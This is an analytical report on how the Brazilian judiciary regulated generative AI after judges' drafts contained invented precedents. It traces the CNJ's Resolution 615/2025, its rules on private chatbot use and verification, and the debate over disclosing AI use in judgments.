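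The nearest foreign parallel comes from Portugal, where the judicial council opened a disciplinary process in 2025 against judges of the Lisbon Court of Appeal. The judges had allegedly used ChatGPT to draft a ruling that contained made-up laws and case law, and defence lawyers complained. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling*. The headline overstates the outcome, because the AI-generated summary below it reports only that the process had begun.

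A 2026 ruling from Minas Gerais, which acquitted a man accused of raping a 12-year-old girl, had a different fault. Its published text still contained an instruction to an AI tool. The summary in the OECD's *AI Use in Judicial Decision Leads to Acquittal in Child Rape Case* mentions no invented precedent. It links the AI directly to the acquittal, but it also describes the tool as rewriting parts of the decision, which a judge could ask for after deciding the outcome. The leftover instruction strongly suggests poor proofreading, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot decided the case.

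An appeal judge from that state has been suspended since February 2026, when the national inspectorate began investigating allegations of sexual crimes against him and his vote to acquit a man accused of raping a minor. This appears to be the same acquittal. Folhapress (2026) reported in *CNJ abre processo disciplinar contra desembargador acusado de abuso sexual* that the CNJ unanimously opened a disciplinary proceeding in June and kept him suspended. The stated grounds were the alleged sexual abuse and supposed irregularities in his work as a judge, and the report does not mention AI. The suspension is a precaution during the proceeding, not a penalty.

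In September 2026, a court order from Blumenau, in Santa Catarina, also appeared with instructions to an AI tool still in it, according to O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026), which gives no disciplinary outcome. Other mistakes may never reach an inspectorate. An aide in a state court where the judge encourages AI use told Galf about a judgment that named witnesses who were never part of the case. The court corrected the text after one of the parties questioned it.

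## How far the case shaped the CNJ's rules on generative AI

When Rodrigues signed the Acre decision, Resolution 332/2020 set the CNJ's rules on AI. It already required human supervision, but the CNJ's technology committee concluded in 2023 that its aim had been to set guidelines for programs that courts build, alone or with partners, to manage cases and assist judges. The committee reached this conclusion after reviewing the minutes of a drafting meeting of 1 April 2020, and the CNJ reproduced its opinion in the June 2024 ruling on ChatGPT.

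The duties in the 2020 resolution fit that aim. A court with an AI project had to inform the CNJ and deposit the model in Sinapses, the council's platform for storing and auditing the courts' AI. These duties would not have alerted anyone to a clerk using a chatbot in a browser, because the clerk had no project to report or model to deposit. The principle of supervision still applied to the clerk's draft, as the TRF1's inspector argued in his circular.

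Resolution 615/2025 closed much of this gap. It came little more than a year after the Acre case, but the timing is only limited evidence that the case produced it.

### The petition that came first

The petitioner who asked the CNJ in early 2023 to ban ChatGPT wanted judges to use it only for amusement. He argued that a judge cannot transfer the power to decide a case to a program. As an example of its unreliability, he said it had overlooked Brazil's specific law on genocide in a hypothetical case.

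When Schoucair refused the interim ban for lack of evidence, he added that he had found nothing about ChatGPT in Sinapses. This absence was weak evidence, since Sinapses recorded the courts' own projects, not what staff did in a browser. In the same decision, the CNJ quoted OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT writes plausible answers that are incorrect or nonsensical. The council had therefore documented the basic risk in February 2023, eight months before the TRF1's circular.

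Schoucair asked the technology committee, chaired by councillor Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, for an opinion. The CNJ's technology department replied first, on 9 August 2023. It suggested four measures to reduce the risks of large language models and proposed a working group to consider revising the 2020 resolution. The group would cover at least governance, auditing, and which uses to permit, regulate or prohibit.

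The committee agreed and announced that it would propose the group to the CNJ's president. Its opinion is undated in the ruling, but the footnotes show that the author consulted web pages on 4 October and 9 November 2023, so he probably began work before the circular of 31 October and finished after it. He discussed the European Union's planned AI law, an American executive order and a bill in the Brazilian Senate, but not the Acre case.

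| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | Schoucair refuses an interim ban on ChatGPT and requests a technical opinion |
| 9 August 2023 | The CNJ's technology department proposes a working group |
| 31 October 2023 | The TRF1's circular describes the Acre case |
| 13 November 2023 | The CNJ confirms its inquiry into Rodrigues |
| 30 November 2023 | Ordinance 338 creates the working group |
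| 21 June 2024 | The full council rejects the petition |
| 25–27 September 2024 | The CNJ holds a public hearing on a draft |
| 18 February 2025 | The full council approves the new rules |
| 11 March 2025 | The CNJ issues Resolution 615 |

### Influence on the timing

The best evidence for the case's influence is that the CNJ issued Ordinance 338 17 days after confirming the inquiry. The council had had the proposal for a group since August, and a foreign press story about a judge and ChatGPT would have been a good reason to act on it. But the committee was already working on its opinion in early October, and it had other reasons for urgency, including the American order. The case may have brought the group forward by some weeks or months, but the CNJ would very likely have revised its 2020 rules even without it.

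The petition's outcome fits this reading. The committee considered the petition the wrong type of proceeding because the petitioner had not challenged a specific administrative act. Schoucair reclassified it so that the council could examine the request, then voted to reject it, noting that the working group was already studying the subject. He still saw no proof that the courts used ChatGPT, although this use was already fairly well known. In April 2024 the state court of Paraíba had publicised a course for judges called "Legal Writing with ChatGPT", which Ferrari and colleagues cite as an example of official training.

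### Influence on the content

The new rules came fairly directly from the petition. Bandeira de Mello chaired the committee that answered it, coordinated the working group and supervised the drafting of the resolution. The three subjects that the technology department listed in August 2023 became part of the group's mandate and then chapters of the resolution, covering governance, auditing and risk categories. The risk categories resemble those in the European proposal and the Senate bill, both of which the committee had described.

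The preamble to the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) cites the September 2024 hearing, the working group's report and, by the petition's case number, the committee's opinion. It does not cite the Acre case or any other incident. It lists threats to national sovereignty, information security, privacy and personal data, and the risk of more biased or discriminatory results, but not the risk of false content. A discussion of Acre in the group's report or at the hearing would be better evidence of the case's influence than anything in the preamble.

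One change in the preamble does relate to the problem that the Acre case exposed. The draft that the CNJ (2024) put to the hearing had no separate recital on the writing of judgments. The final version adds one, which states that using generative AI to help produce judicial decisions requires transparency and requires judges to oversee, review and intervene. A list of values also now includes the duty to give reasons. The Acre case could have prompted these additions, but they could also have come from any participant in the three-day hearing who was worried about machine-written judgments.

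Ferrari, a member of the group, gives a different origin for the rules. She and her co-authors write that the need for new rules became clear as generative AI spread through the courts. Judges were trying ChatGPT and Claude on their own, while some courts were already building tools. The article's section on Brazil does not mention Acre, and its example of hallucinations causing trouble in court is British.

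Ferrari's account carries weight because she was present, although, as a federal judge, she might have preferred not to dwell on a colleague's disciplinary case. Her account is also compatible with the case having had some influence, since the Acre draft was one instance of the individual use she describes. Overall, the evidence suggests that the case illustrated a problem the CNJ had already decided to address, and that it had no identifiable effect on the text of the rules.

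### The ban that disappeared

If the Acre case had determined the content of the CNJ's rules, they would most likely have barred staff from using their own chatbot accounts. The September 2024 draft did this by prohibiting private subscriptions and allowing judges and staff to use chatbots only through access that their court enabled, supplied and monitored. A committee could authorise exceptions.

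The working group approved a new text on 12 December 2024, according to the published version (CNJ, 2025). Under the council's final resolution, access to AI tools through the court is preferable but not required. Where a court offers no AI tool trained and adapted for judicial work, article 19 lets judges, staff and other collaborators subscribe to a commercial one.

The resolution is more permissive than the TRF1's circular, which advised against searching for precedents with unapproved open tools. Under article 19, a commercial tool needs no prior approval. The resolution also creates a national AI committee, which may restrict a tool if it breaks the conditions on private use or if there is good reason to fear that it will.

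A sensible argument for this change is that judges and staff were already using these tools, and a ban that many of them ignored would have hidden the practice. The counterargument is that a court which supplies the tool can choose one that searches real rulings and records requests, while a private account may do neither.

### The Acre draft under the new rules

An aide preparing the same draft today in a court without its own AI tool could lawfully use a private ChatGPT account, but only under certain conditions.

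The aide would first need training in the limits and risks of such tools, and the courts and their schools have to provide it. Nobody has reported whether Rodrigues's advisor had such training. A short course would probably have covered hallucinations, since they are among the best-known limits of chatbots.

The rules also depend on the type of task. The resolution's annex treats producing supporting texts for judicial acts as low risk, provided that the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. It treats formulating conclusions about how the law or precedents apply to particular facts as high risk, and article 19 prohibits private tools for high-risk purposes. A single paragraph can involve both kinds of task. An aide may ask ChatGPT to tidy a summary of the STJ's position, but asking it to explain why that position decides the case is probably high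 risk. Too little is known about the Acre draft to tell which category it fell into.

The judge would then have to interpret, verify and review the output, and would remain fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. Article 20, on tools that courts buy, uses the same words. A reference to an STJ ruling is information, so a judge could no longer argue that the CNJ's rules on AI concern only the outcome. But the article does not define verification or expressly require anyone to look up each precedent, so a judge who carefully read a plausible draft might claim to have complied.

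Article 19 also requires judges to inform the court when a member of their team uses a commercial tool. This provision would probably have mattered most to Rodrigues, because judges have to ask their staff about such tools in order to report them. It weakens the excuse that a judge did not know an aide was using a chatbot.

In the English translation of the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), this information goes to the local "Judicial Oversight Office", but in the official Portuguese text it goes to the court. The translator may have worked from an earlier version. If so, the council removed the oversight office from the process before publication, which would make reporting less intimidating for judges.

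Enforcement is mild. The national committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character", though it can refer its findings to the competent authority. Courts must also report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them. These are defined as incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the provision of services. An invented precedent in a judgment might count as harm to a service, but the wording better fits a software failure. A clear statement that it does count would give Brazil a central record of such cases, which it now lacks.

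### What happened after March 2025

The resolution took effect in July 2025, 120 days after its publication, and revoked the 2020 rules. The only change to it since then, made by the CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), alters the membership of the national committee and leaves article 19 as it was. The committee also received internal rules in 2026, the CNJ's *Regimento Interno do Comitê Nacional de Inteligência Artificial do Judiciário*. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), in which the council approved a technical opinion from the committee, deals with hidden commands aimed at the courts' AI tools, not with invented precedents.

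The clearest instruction on citations came from the judicial school of Rio de Janeiro rather than the CNJ. In November 2026 the school published a manual by the appeal judge Cláudio dell'Orto and the professor Walter Aranha Capanema. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the manual tells judges to check every legal reference at its original source and to make sure that the precedent supports the argument. The manual is educational and does not bind judges.

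Some offices already work this way. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf that he moved to a civil court in 2025 assuming he would need AI to handle the caseload. He discussed using AI openly with his team and says he has always insisted that they check everything. This is one judge's description of his own practice, and no published figure shows how common it is.

A survey found AI in use in 94% of the judiciary, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies (Camargo, 2026, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*). The 94% figure appears to count institutions that use any form of AI, so it does not measure how many judges draft with a chatbot.

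### Whether judges should have to disclose AI use

Article 19 of the resolution lets judges decide whether to tell the parties that they used generative AI to help write a decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Elsewhere, the resolution requires courts to inform the public clearly when AI is part of a service, such as a virtual assistant.

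Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data that Motta reported in December 2026. Disclosure is optional, so the rest are not necessarily breaking a rule, and some of them may not use AI or may disclose it only sometimes. A better test of compliance would be the share of AI-assisted drafts that appear in courts' internal records, or the share of private subscriptions that judges report.

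Critics object to both the secrecy and the arrangement behind it. In *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, Brochado and Soares (2026) question the limits of the judiciary's self-regulation. In *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, Barboza and Buss (2026) argue that the resolution still does not control decisive stages of judging. Queiroz, writing about the Rio manual, argues that a tool that selects and orders the material can influence how a judge sees the facts, even if the judge decides alone. He adds that the manual does not show how courts would verify compliance.

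The resolution's text also supports the critics. Its first article promises transparency only if this does not harm the "efficiency or credibility" of proceedings and decisions, which can be read as putting the courts' reputation ahead of the parties' interest in knowing. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak on the national committee, but only CNJ councillors, judges, the council's staff and the judicial schools may vote.

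Defenders of the rule can answer that parties appeal against a decision's reasons, which are public whether a person or an AI drafted them. If most judgments eventually involve some AI, readers will learn very little from a standard notice on each. A notice can also put a judgment at risk, since the Federal District panel annulled two judgments that contained one. As for self-regulation, the full CNJ includes lawyers, prosecutors and citizens as well as judges, and judicial independence is a good reason to keep the government from supervising how judges write.

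The defence is strongest for invented precedents, because anyone can look up a citation. As far as is known, the lawyer in the Acre case found the false rulings without a notice. The defence is much weaker where AI has summarised the evidence or left out an argument, because the finished judgment may contain no trace of that. The parties then depend on the internal record, which article 19 does not let them see. Letting a losing party request the entry for its own case would answer much of the objection without requiring a notice on every judgment.
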